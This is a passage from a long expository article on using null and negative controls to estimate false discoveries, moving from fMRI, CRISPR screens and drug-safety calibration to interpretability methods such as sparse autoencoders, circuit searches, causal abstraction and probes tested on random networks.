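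Other researchers disputed how many studies this affects. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a reply, argues that cluster tests fail only at a low cluster-forming threshold, where the theory behind them is a poor approximation. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) point out that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans. Stanford's *Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015) notes that one method in the FSL package was an exception. Discover's *Cluster Failure* reports that the original paper's alarming figure of "some 40,000 fMRI studies" was the total number of fMRI studies, not the number of invalid ones. The main result held up better. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) answered their critics by testing more event timings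 and examining noise from the body, and they reached the same conclusion.

A standard correction removed the salmon's false positives, but *Cluster failure* used null data with realistic noise to find false positives in analyses that already included a correction. This is a reason to run nulls even through interpretability pipelines that produce textbook p-values and correct for multiple tests.

### Why shuffling fails for signals that drift

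Permutation worked well in *Cluster failure* because it moved people between groups without altering their scans. Shuffling the time points within a recording is much less safe.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a neuron's firing rate follows an animal's running speed. Both drift over minutes, perhaps because the animal gets tired or the electrode shifts. Two unrelated signals that drift often rise or fall together for long stretches, which can produce a large correlation. The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. If the researchers shuffle the time points to create a null, they destroy the drift along with any real relationship, so they end up comparing signals that drift with nulls that don't.

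The size of the error is easy to work out in a simple case. Let each signal consist of n measurements, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between successive measurements in each signal. If the signals are unrelated and their autocorrelation fades geometrically, the variance of the correlation between them is approximately

(1/n) × (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 − ρ₁ρ₂)

With 1,000 measurements and both ρ values at 0.9, correlations with unrelated neurons have a standard deviation of about 0.098. Shuffling sets ρ to zero, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.032. Researchers would then accept any correlation beyond ±0.062 as significant at the 5% level, and about 53% of unrelated neurons would pass. Neither more shuffles nor the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can correct these p-values. Bennett and colleagues, who had not corrected for autocorrelation in their salmon scan, similarly noted that drift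 and autocorrelation need remedies separate from any correction for multiple tests.

A better null keeps the drift. Researchers can slide one signal along the other by a random amount, or pair the neuron with running speeds from a different session, which can't have any relationship with its firing. These nulls are harder to get in large numbers. Sliding by less than the time scale of the drift produces nearly the same alignment, and a study with 19 other sessions can't give a p-value below 1/20. The small number of nulls reflects how little independent evidence a slowly drifting recording contains, a limit that shuffling hides. In interpretability, a latent that follows the topic of a document also changes slowly from token to token, so shuffled tokens would make a poor null for it.

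### Controls that cut DNA and controls that don't

Geneticists have compared two kinds of null directly, with thousands of each in the same experiment. They use pooled CRISPR screens to find which genes a cell needs. The enzyme Cas9 cuts DNA wherever a short molecule called a guide RNA matches the sequence, and the cell often disables the gene when it repairs the cut. Geneticists put tens of thousands of different guides into a large population of cells, mostly one guide per cell, and count how common each guide is after two or three weeks of growth. If the guides against a gene have become rare, cells without that gene probably grew poorly or died.

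The counts are noisy, so geneticists compare each gene's guides with negative-control guides. The usual control is a *non-targeting* guide, which matches nothing in the genome. *Genome-scale measurement of off-target activity using Cas9 toxicity in high-throughput screens* (Morgens, Wainberg and colleagues, 2017) used non-targeting guides made by scrambling the sequences of real guides, as proteomics researchers shuffle peptides to make decoys. The cell produces these guides and loads them into Cas9 like any others, but Cas9 has nothing to cut.

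To test whether it matters that non-targeting guides don't cut the genome, Morgens and colleagues built a library with about ten guides for each of some 20,500 human genes, plus 5,644 non-targeting guides and 6,750 *safe-targeting* guides, which cut the genome in places with no known function. They chose these places by excluding genes, evolutionarily conserved sequences, and regions with signs of regulatory activity in any of 127 cell types.

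In all three cell lines tested, cells with safe-targeting guides grew more slowly than cells with non-targeting guides, probably because cells respond to DNA damage by slowing their growth, wherever the cut is. Non-targeting guides don't cut DNA, so using them as controls left out this effect and made the p-values for genes too small. In one leukaemia cell line, at a stated FDR of 1%, the analysis found about 2,100 genes with non-targeting controls and about 1,900 with safe-targeting ones.

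At a 1% false discovery rate, about 21 genes in a list of 2,100 would be false positives. If all 200 genes whose inclusion depends on the choice of control are false positives, the actual rate is about 10%. Some of them probably have real but weak effects, so the actual rate may be well below that.

Morgens and colleagues also screened for genes that affect a cell's resistance to the poison ricin. Non-targeting guides again understated the background noise, but this time the analysis was too lenient in some cases and too strict in others.

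Hart, Tong and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation and Design of Genome-Wide CRISPR/SpCas9 Knockout Screens*, found the same problem when they compared about 1,000 non-targeting guides with guides that cut genes that cells don't need. In four cell lines, the non-targeting guides appeared to make cells grow faster. This is probably because the analysis sets the effect of a typical guide to zero, and a typical guide cuts DNA, so cells that escape the damage seem to have an advantage. Hart and colleagues concluded that controls should cut DNA too.

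A control guide that cuts DNA may still make fewer cuts than the guides it is compared with. Morgens and colleagues found that guides with extra matching sites elsewhere in the genome were more toxic. Cancer cells can also carry many copies of one stretch of DNA, and a guide that matches it cuts every copy. A safe-targeting guide that cuts once will understate the toxicity that cutting alone causes in such cases.

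### The same average with a different spread

CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) uses a disabled form of Cas9 that attaches to DNA and represses nearby genes without cutting, which removes the main reason for preferring safe-targeting guides. *Multicenter integrated analysis of noncoding CRISPRi screens* (Yao, Tycko and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 guides of each type and found no significant difference in their average effects (p = 0.23). The screens in this comparison measured the activity of particular genes instead of cell growth, which may also have contributed to the different result.

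The two controls were still not interchangeable. The effects of safe-targeting guides had a variance of 1.17, compared with 0.86 for non-targeting guides. If both sets of effects are normally distributed with the same mean, about 9% of safe-targeting guides would exceed a threshold that 5% of non-targeting guides exceed in either direction. So if safe-targeting guides better represent an ineffective real guide, a geneticist who compared only the averages and set the threshold with non-targeting guides would get nearly twice as many false positives as intended.

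Assuming a normal curve is risky. In *CRISPhieRmix*, Daley, Lin and colleagues (2018) found that the effects of negative-control guides have longer tails than a normal curve, typically in the direction the screen is designed to detect. Rare but large effects on unintended parts of the genome may partly explain this. A skewed, heavy-tailed curve fitted better than a normal one in all four sets of controls they compared.

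The tails of the null distribution matter most when there are few nulls. Ranking a score against a small set of nulls can't produce a very small p-value, so analysts may instead fit a normal curve to the nulls and calculate p-values from that. For 10,000 empty units, a normal curve predicts 0.3 scores more than four standard deviations above the mean. A t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation has heavier tails and predicts about 18. If the scores followed that t-distribution, a pipeline that relied on the normal curve would report most of those 18 as near-certain discoveries.

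Daley and colleagues saw a smaller error of this kind in real data. They used 93 genes that geneticists had already classified as essential or non-essential to test a version of their method that assumed normal distributions. At a stated FDR of 10%, it reported 51 genes as essential, but nine of them (18%) were not. They attribute the excess errors to assuming a normal null, although with so few genes chance could account for part of the gap.

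A common approach estimates the null distribution from the central peak of the candidates' scores, on the reasonable assumption that most candidates are empty. Daley and colleagues point out that this fails when one tail is longer than expected from the peak, so the analysis needs real negative controls.

### Outcomes that a drug can't cause

Some side effects are too rare to appear in clinical trials, so drug-safety researchers look for them in health records. Patients who take a drug differ from those who don't, for example in age, frailty and how often they see a doctor, and statistical adjustment rarely removes every difference. The remaining differences cause *systematic error*, which doesn't shrink as the number of patients grows, so a very large study can give a precise and highly significant answer that is wrong.

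A *negative-control outcome* is one that the drug can't plausibly cause, such as an ingrown nail. If a study finds that a blood-pressure drug raises the risk of ingrown nails, something is wrong with the study. One such outcome can only show that there is a problem, but with several dozen, researchers can estimate how large the errors usually are and adjust their p-values, a method called *empirical calibration*.

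Martijn Schuemie and four co-authors introduced the method in 2014. They applied three published study designs to drugs that nobody believed to cause the outcome being studied, and far more than 5% of the results were significant at p < 0.05. Calibration reduced the share to about 5%. They then applied the same adjustment to the published literature and estimated that at least 54% of findings with p < 0.05 were not actually significant. That estimate is much less certain than the result for the three designs, because it assumes that other studies have similar biases.

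Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, set out the calculation. Let β̂ be the logarithm of the estimated risk ratio and s its standard error. An ordinary test assumes that if the drug has no effect, β̂ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². Calibration adds a systematic error that varies from outcome to outcome, with mean μ and variance σ². The negative controls provide estimates of μ and σ. If the drug has no effect, then

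β̂ ~ N(μ, σ² + s²)

and the test statistic becomes

z = (β̂ − μ)/√(σ² + s²)

The mean error μ shifts the null distribution, and σ² widens it. With more patients s approaches zero, but σ doesn't.

The paper applies this to the 2009 swine flu vaccine, with 93 negative controls, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. One study design compared each person's health soon after vaccination with their health at other times, and had almost no systematic error. The other compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, and had large errors that mostly made the vaccine look harmful. The vaccine, health records and list of controls were the same, so the difference came from the design. An interpretability pipeline would need its own null results, because those from a different pipeline could be badly misleading even for the same model.

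### Ten significant results out of 22 nulls

Curman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, show how much calibration can change a result. They compared 399,615 patients diagnosed with psychological stress with an equal number of matched patients without that diagnosis, and looked for later cases of eight skin diseases. Only hidradenitis suppurativa, which causes painful lumps under the skin, appeared to be more common after stress. Its hazard ratio was 1.20, meaning that new cases occurred at a 20% higher rate.

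The researchers also tested 22 negative-control outcomes, including bunions and tennis elbow. Ten were significant at the study's threshold of 0.00625, compared with an average of 0.14 expected by chance alone.

From these 22 results, they estimated that outcomes with no true effect would usually have hazard ratios between 0.88 and 1.18, centred on 1.02. On the logarithmic scale, μ is about 0.023 and σ about 0.075. For hidradenitis suppurativa, β̂ is 0.182 and s is about 0.030. The ordinary z is 0.182/0.030, or about 6. The calibrated one is

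(0.182 − 0.023)/√(0.075² + 0.030²) ≈ 2

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05 (the published figure is 0.049). That is well short of the study's threshold. Nearly all of the change comes from σ. If the researchers had subtracted the average bias and ignored its spread, z would still have been above 5.

After calibration, none of the 22 negative controls was significant. This is weak evidence that the calibration worked, because the researchers had fitted the null distribution to those same 22 outcomes. A fairer test would calibrate each control using only the others. The positive controls are more informative, because they show that the method didn't make everything insignificant. Stress still clearly predicted depression (hazard ratio 2.32 after calibration, 2.38 before) and burns (1.53 after, 1.56 before). But with σ at 0.075, calibration makes hazard ratios below about 1.25 undetectable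 at the study's threshold, however many patients take part.

The original plan had only two negative controls, appendix removal and age-related hearing loss, and neither was significant. The researchers added the other 20 after peer review, and the full set showed that the design was clearly unsound. Adding them so late is a weakness because the researchers already knew their main results, although the additions counted against their only positive finding.

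The individual controls also show more than one kind of bias. Patients with a stress diagnosis saw doctors more often, 11.3 times a year against 8.7, which should have led to more diagnoses of every kind. Yet they had fewer recorded moles (a hazard ratio of 0.83), perhaps because they had fewer routine skin checks. For hearing loss, the direction of the bias depended on the comparison group. The hazard ratio was 1.10 in the main analysis but 0.64 in a comparison with patients who had colds or blocked ears, who are more likely to have their hearing checked.

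Researchers can also use negative controls to decide which analyses to discard. In *Objective study validity diagnostics*, Conover, Ryan and colleagues (2025) ran 11,716 analyses of blood-pressure drugs in which the right answer was no effect. The 95% confidence intervals excluded that answer 15.2% of the time instead of 5%. When the researchers kept only the analyses that passed five checks with thresholds set in advance, the share fell to 3.9%, but only 14% of the analyses passed. One check, which required that more than half of the patients could plausibly have received either drug, brought the share down to 4.7% on its own. A check for adequate sample size made almost no difference. Interpretability researchers could use null components in the same way to find out which of a pipeline's filters remove false findings.

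### Nulls must share the errors of the real items

Empirical calibration assumes that the systematic error for the outcome under study comes from the same distribution as the errors for the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no systematic error. Even in the skin study, the assumption is doubtful for some controls. Doctors often notice moles by chance, but patients usually report hidradenitis suppurativa themselves, so the bias for moles may differ from the bias for hidradenitis suppurativa.

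In *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) tested what happens when negative controls don't share the study's bias. They simulated studies of 50,000 patients with a hidden factor that affected both the treatment and the outcome. Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 31% of the time. When the hidden factor also affected the negative controls, calibration raised this to between 79% and 91%, mainly by making the intervals four or five times wider. Calibration raised it only to 36% when the controls were unaffected, and using 30 of these controls instead of five added one percentage point.

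A null needs to share every property that can make a real item pass, except the effect under study. Those properties depend on the measurement. A control guide needs to cut DNA if the experiment measures cell growth with active Cas9, but cutting is irrelevant in CRISPRi. A null for a neural recording needs the same slow drift as the real recording, but drift doesn't matter when researchers swap whole people between groups. Researchers often can't tell in advance which properties matter. Geneticists learned that cutting does by running two kinds of null side by side and getting different results.

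Nulls made more like the real items may also have some of the effect being tested. Morgens and colleagues found that their safe-targeting guides behaved differently from guides against supposedly non-essential genes, and suggest that some of those genes may be weakly essential. Yao and colleagues warn of a similar risk with safe-targeting guides, because a site with no activity in the cell types on record could be active in a new one. In neural networks, a noisy copy of a learned latent shares more of a real latent's quirks than a random direction does, but it may also keep some of the latent's meaning.

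## How often do interpretability methods find structure in random networks and random dictionaries?

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that some methods still produced plausible-looking maps. If a method's maps look the same after the weights are randomized, they can't explain what the network learned.

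Researchers have since run similar tests on language models. In some tests, they randomise the network and apply the method as usual. In others, they keep the trained network and randomise part of the method, such as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary (its set of directions).

### A random BERT and 300 film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration on a version of BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over the tokens of each sentence. At each layer, they took the principal components of these averages (the directions along which they varied most) and tested each one for correlation with the sentence's sentiment. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. Simple probes trained on each layer also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better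 than chance.

The researchers deliberately left out any correction for multiple testing, to imitate the original salmon scan. The individual correlations were weak, and the researchers expect a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction to remove them.

No such correction removes the probe's success, because the success isn't due to chance. BERT still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that sentences containing the vector for "wonderful" tend to be favourable.

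This also means the correlations may not be pure noise. If the activations carry information about sentiment, some directions really correlate with it, and with enough reviews those correlations could remain significant after any correction. To find out whether training produced them, researchers need to compare the trained network with a random one.

### Autoencoders trained on random language models

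Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each Pythia model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

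| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
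| Noise control | Fresh random noise for every token | Trained |

The noise control was meant to fail, because it gives the same word a different vector each time the word appears, so a latent has nothing consistent to respond to.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, a language model wrote a short explanation based on the texts that activated the latent most. A language model then read the explanation along with texts in which some tokens were marked, and judged whether the marked tokens were the ones that had activated the latent. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect judgement gives a score of 1.

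In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations.

The overlap is not universal. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower relative to the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and another in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random models. They suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are sparse, meaning that a given word or idea appears in only a few places, while useful concepts in chess need not be rare.

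Another of their results suggests that the interpretability score is insensitive to how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, as well as to training. On the one-billion-parameter model, they trained a very crude autoencoder that had only twice as many latents as activation dimensions and used four at a time. The standard one had 64 times as many latents as dimensions and used 32 at a time. The crude autoencoder reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its interpretability scores were about the same.

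#### Where trained and random models differ

Latents from the randomised models mostly responded to single words. One from layer 20 of a fully re-randomised model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Others fired on "papers" or "trainers". But a latent from layer 8 of the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

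Heap and colleagues measured this difference with *entropy*, which is low when a latent's activity is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread over many. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. Some latents in the trained models fired on many different tokens and still had an accurate explanation, whereas latents in the randomised models tended to have worse explanations when they fired on more tokens.

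The average interpretability score doesn't show this difference because a latent that detects one word is easy to explain. The explanation can still be wrong. For example, the language model described the "Stark" latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. If a pipeline published this label for a network that had learned nothing, it would report a concept that the latent doesn't detect.

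Whether the latent is a false finding depends on the claim. A researcher would be right to claim that it detects the word "Stark", but wrong to claim that the network learned to represent the word or uses it for anything.

### Why random layers preserve the structure of text

The simplest explanation uses one line of algebra. Suppose that an activation vector x is a sum of a few feature directions. If the directions are the columns of a matrix D, and z lists how strongly each feature is present (mostly zeros), then x = Dz. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

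Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z unchanged. Any sparsity in z therefore remains, and an autoencoder can find the same features along the new directions.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so this argument isn't conclusive. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial sparse data through a small random network with a non-linear step, and trained autoencoders on the output. The output was still sparse, but it was nearly as sparse when the input was pure noise, which suggests that random networks may also create sparse structure. In similar tests on word vectors, a random network again seemed to make its input sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or creating structure matters more in full language models.

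In the noise control, trained weights with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance, while random weights with consistent embeddings scored close to the trained model. So the scores seem to depend more on each word having a consistent vector than on anything the later layers learned. The control is an imperfect test of this, because noise also prevents a trained model from carrying out its usual computations.

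### Artificial data with known features

A random network has no learned features to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether autoencoders find features that are known to be present. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four popular kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so the true directions were a possible solution.

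When all the directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the directions. For one of them, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The exception was TopK, which recovered 99.9% of the directions. It uses a fixed number of latents on every data point, while the other three have looser limits. Korznikov and colleagues think the strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success also shows that it is possible to recover 3,200 directions from 100 dimensions, so the number of directions alone doesn't explain why the other three failed.

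In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare directions contribute little to the average reconstruction error, so an autoencoder can miss them and still reconstruct the data almost as well.

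These percentages measure power. Researchers can also use them to estimate the false discovery proportion, because there are as many latents as true directions. If an autoencoder found 8% of the directions, with one latent for each, then the other 92% of its latents matched no true direction.

### Partly random autoencoders on a trained network

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. An autoencoder has two halves. The *encoder* computes how active each latent is on a given token, and the *decoder* contains the latents' directions, which it adds together to rewrite the activations. The study had three baselines:

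- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** a random, fixed direction determines which activations excite each latent, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

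The researchers compared these with fully trained autoencoders on four measures. Reconstruction is the share of variance explained. Interpretability is the accuracy with which a language model, given a description of a latent, predicts which texts activate it. Sparse probing tests how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept, such as a text's sentiment or language. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, copying latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer for the language spoken there should still be French.

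In the published headline scores, the baselines reached 0.79 on reconstruction (compared with 0.85 for the trained autoencoder), 0.87 on interpretability (0.90), 0.69 on sparse probing (0.72) and 0.73 on causal editing (0.72). These figures don't all come from the same baseline. The table gives separate results for BatchTopK autoencoders trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

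| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline came close to the fully trained autoencoder on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder did well on reconstruction and editing, but the fully frozen one did better on probing. Random guessing would score 0.50 on probing, so the fully trained autoencoder was 0.22 above chance and the soft-frozen one was 0.16 above.

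Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with the baselines 30 times on each measure, across two kinds of autoencoder, three model layers and five frozen variants. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Each autoencoder had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two were equal. The results do show that a partly random autoencoder can score highly, so a high score alone is poor evidence of meaningful features.

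The sparse probing result arises partly because the test picks the best of each autoencoder's 73,728 latents for each concept. Even when random directions determined what activated each latent, the best latent scored 0.64, achieving about 60% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues note that some latents in a dictionary this large will match a concept by chance.

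#### An editing score that a failed autoencoder can reach

The editing results on the other two layers in the study are less informative than they look. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it preserves the others. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51, so all of these edits may have done very little.

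A failed autoencoder in the Llama-3-8B results supports this reading. This frozen-decoder autoencoder explained none of the variance, and its latents predicted concepts no better than guessing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. A small gap between a trained autoencoder and a baseline means little on a layer where a broken autoencoder scores nearly as well. The results from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are better evidence because the scores there are well above 0.5.

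TopK had done well on the artificial data, but on real activations its frozen versions also came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that its earlier success was an artefact of the simple data. That doesn't follow, because if these measures can't distinguish learned features from random directions, they also can't show whether TopK found real features. TopK again matched the true directions best on a second artificial benchmark, which had more realistic correlations between features.

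### Can a baseline that still learns serve as a null?

None of the three baselines is a pure null, because the researchers left part of each one free to learn. How much this matters for a measure depends on which part the measure uses.

Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The baselines with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still learn their encoders from the data, so the soft-frozen autoencoder's interpretability score, which is almost as high as the trained one's, also comes from learned firing patterns. The frozen encoder is a fairer null for these two measures, and it did noticeably worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

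In the soft-frozen experiment, the encoder learned to work with directions that had stayed near their random starting points, yet the latents were still easy to describe. A good description of when a latent fires is therefore weak evidence that its direction means anything. This matters for steering because researchers use a latent's direction to steer a model.

"Near" is a loose term here, though, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that turns that far towards a real feature perpendicular to its starting direction reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02 (1/√2304), so a soft-frozen latent can end up roughly 30 times as similar to a real feature as a random direction would be.

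Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting points. This rules out a latent that is exactly aligned with the feature, but a latent could still be strongly aligned with it.

They also raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. They interpret this as evidence that editing hardly depends on learned directions. But fixing the directions completely, from the same kind of random start, lowered the score to 0.56. Most of the loss came from removing the little freedom to move that remained at 0.95, so small learned movements seem to matter a great deal for editing. Even at 0.95, a latent can reach a similarity of 0.31 with a real feature, about 15 times the typical value for a random direction.

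Small movements of the directions are also enough for most of the reconstruction. A JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when its directions had barely moved from their random starting points, and 86% by the end. Good reconstruction early in training therefore isn't evidence that the directions have moved far.

An autoencoder with a random, untrained encoder and decoder would be a cleaner null. Korznikov and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a model that links images with text, but compared trained and random latents only by looking at the images that activated them. In two of the four layers, some trained latents showed clearer concepts than the random ones. In the other two, many trained latents were also hard to interpret.

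### Circuits in random toy networks

Circuit searches have a similar problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These could be read as sequences of logic gates in an average of 536 ways each, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

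The median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These networks had all learned their task, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that exhaustive searches also find many incompatible explanations in random toy networks. A random network still computes some function of its inputs, and a circuit counts as perfect if it gives the same outputs as the whole network. With two binary inputs and one binary output, there are only four cases to match. A subnetwork with random outputs would have a one in 16 chance of matching all four, so a search through thousands of subnetworks would find many matches.

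A perfect score from such a search is therefore weak evidence for any particular circuit. Larger tasks have many more cases to match, but also far more subnetworks to search. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that results from toy networks may not carry over to large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear needs to show why.

### Algorithms fitted to random networks

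In another approach, *causal abstraction*, researchers write down an algorithm with internal variables and search the network's activations for a part that corresponds to each variable. To test a match, they run the network on one input, replace the activations that supposedly hold a variable with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

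The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first train an *alignment map*, a function that transforms the activations so that a few coordinates hold the variable. Most studies use a linear map, which amounts to rotating the axes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more powerful, non-linear maps.

In one of the tasks Sutter and colleagues used, a model has to work out who receives something. A sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then says that Kristi gave something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the researchers reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. In a small random network that had to compare pairs of inputs, they reached over 80%, where guessing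 would give about 50%.

They measured these accuracies on held-out examples, so simple memorisation doesn't explain them. A better explanation is that the map itself works out the order of the names. A powerful enough map can do this because random layers preserve most of the information in a sentence. It can then write whatever activations make the remaining layers produce the right name. The accuracy therefore shows what the map and the network can do together, which researchers can mistake for what the network does alone.

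Sutter and colleagues also prove a general version. If a network solves its task, never gives two inputs the same activations, and can produce every output from every layer, then under two further mild conditions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a map that makes the network match it perfectly. The proof doesn't show that researchers could learn this map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

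Random networks were much harder to fit with linear maps. On the names task, a linear map's accuracy rose as the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training began. The random network is therefore a useful null here, because it shows which version of the method can tell a trained model from an untrained one. This doesn't prove that linear maps are right, since they will miss any variable that a trained network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

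### From average scores to a false discovery rate

Most of these studies compare average scores. If a random network or autoencoder scores as well as a trained one, the score can't show that training produced the features. But an average doesn't determine how many features on a particular list are false.

Suppose that latents from a trained model and a random model both average 0.80 on interpretability, and that a pipeline accepts latents that score above 0.95. If the trained model's scores vary more, perhaps 20% of its latents will pass, compared with 2% of the random model's. The estimated false discovery rate would then be 2% ÷ 20%, or 10%. If 20% of both passed, the estimate would be 100%. The averages are the same in both cases, so researchers need to measure the share of null latents that pass the pipeline's threshold.

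About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. At that threshold, the estimated false discovery rate would be 30% if every trained latent passed, and higher if fewer did. If the 30% figure comes from the full sample of 200 latents, its 95% interval is roughly 24% to 37%.

That calculation depends on the equal-chance assumption, which is doubtful here. A random direction in a trained network's activations may pick up real information, so some of those latents' scores could be justified. Also, an empty latent in an ordinary autoencoder has been trained, and may fire in quite different patterns from a random one.

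The estimated false discovery rate in Heap and colleagues' study depends heavily on which of the two kinds of null is used. If pass rates followed average scores, nearly all the latents found in the largest trained model could be false based on the re-randomised models, but almost none would be based on the noise control. The re-randomised models probably give too high an estimate for later layers, because their latents tend to respond to single words and so are easy to explain. The noise control probably gives too low an estimate, because an empty latent in a working model still receives consistent word vectors. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

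## What do control tasks and random baselines show about probes?

A random network can pass many interpretability tests because it preserves much of the text it processes. Probes have the same problem and a second one, which is that the probe itself learns from labelled examples. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a probe to tell which of ten emotions a text description expressed, using activations from layer 11 of a language model. The probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 10.6% when the training labels were shuffled, so luck doesn't explain the result. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the token embeddings reached 54.5%.

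The probe scored 53 points above the shuffled-label baseline and nine points above the word-count baseline. The 53-point gap supports the claim that the activations carry information about emotion, but only the nine-point gap supports the claim that the network adds something to the words. A probe can also succeed because it learned to compute the property from its training examples, and neither comparison measures that.

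### Random labels for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself. The probes predicted each word's part of speech (one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb) from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

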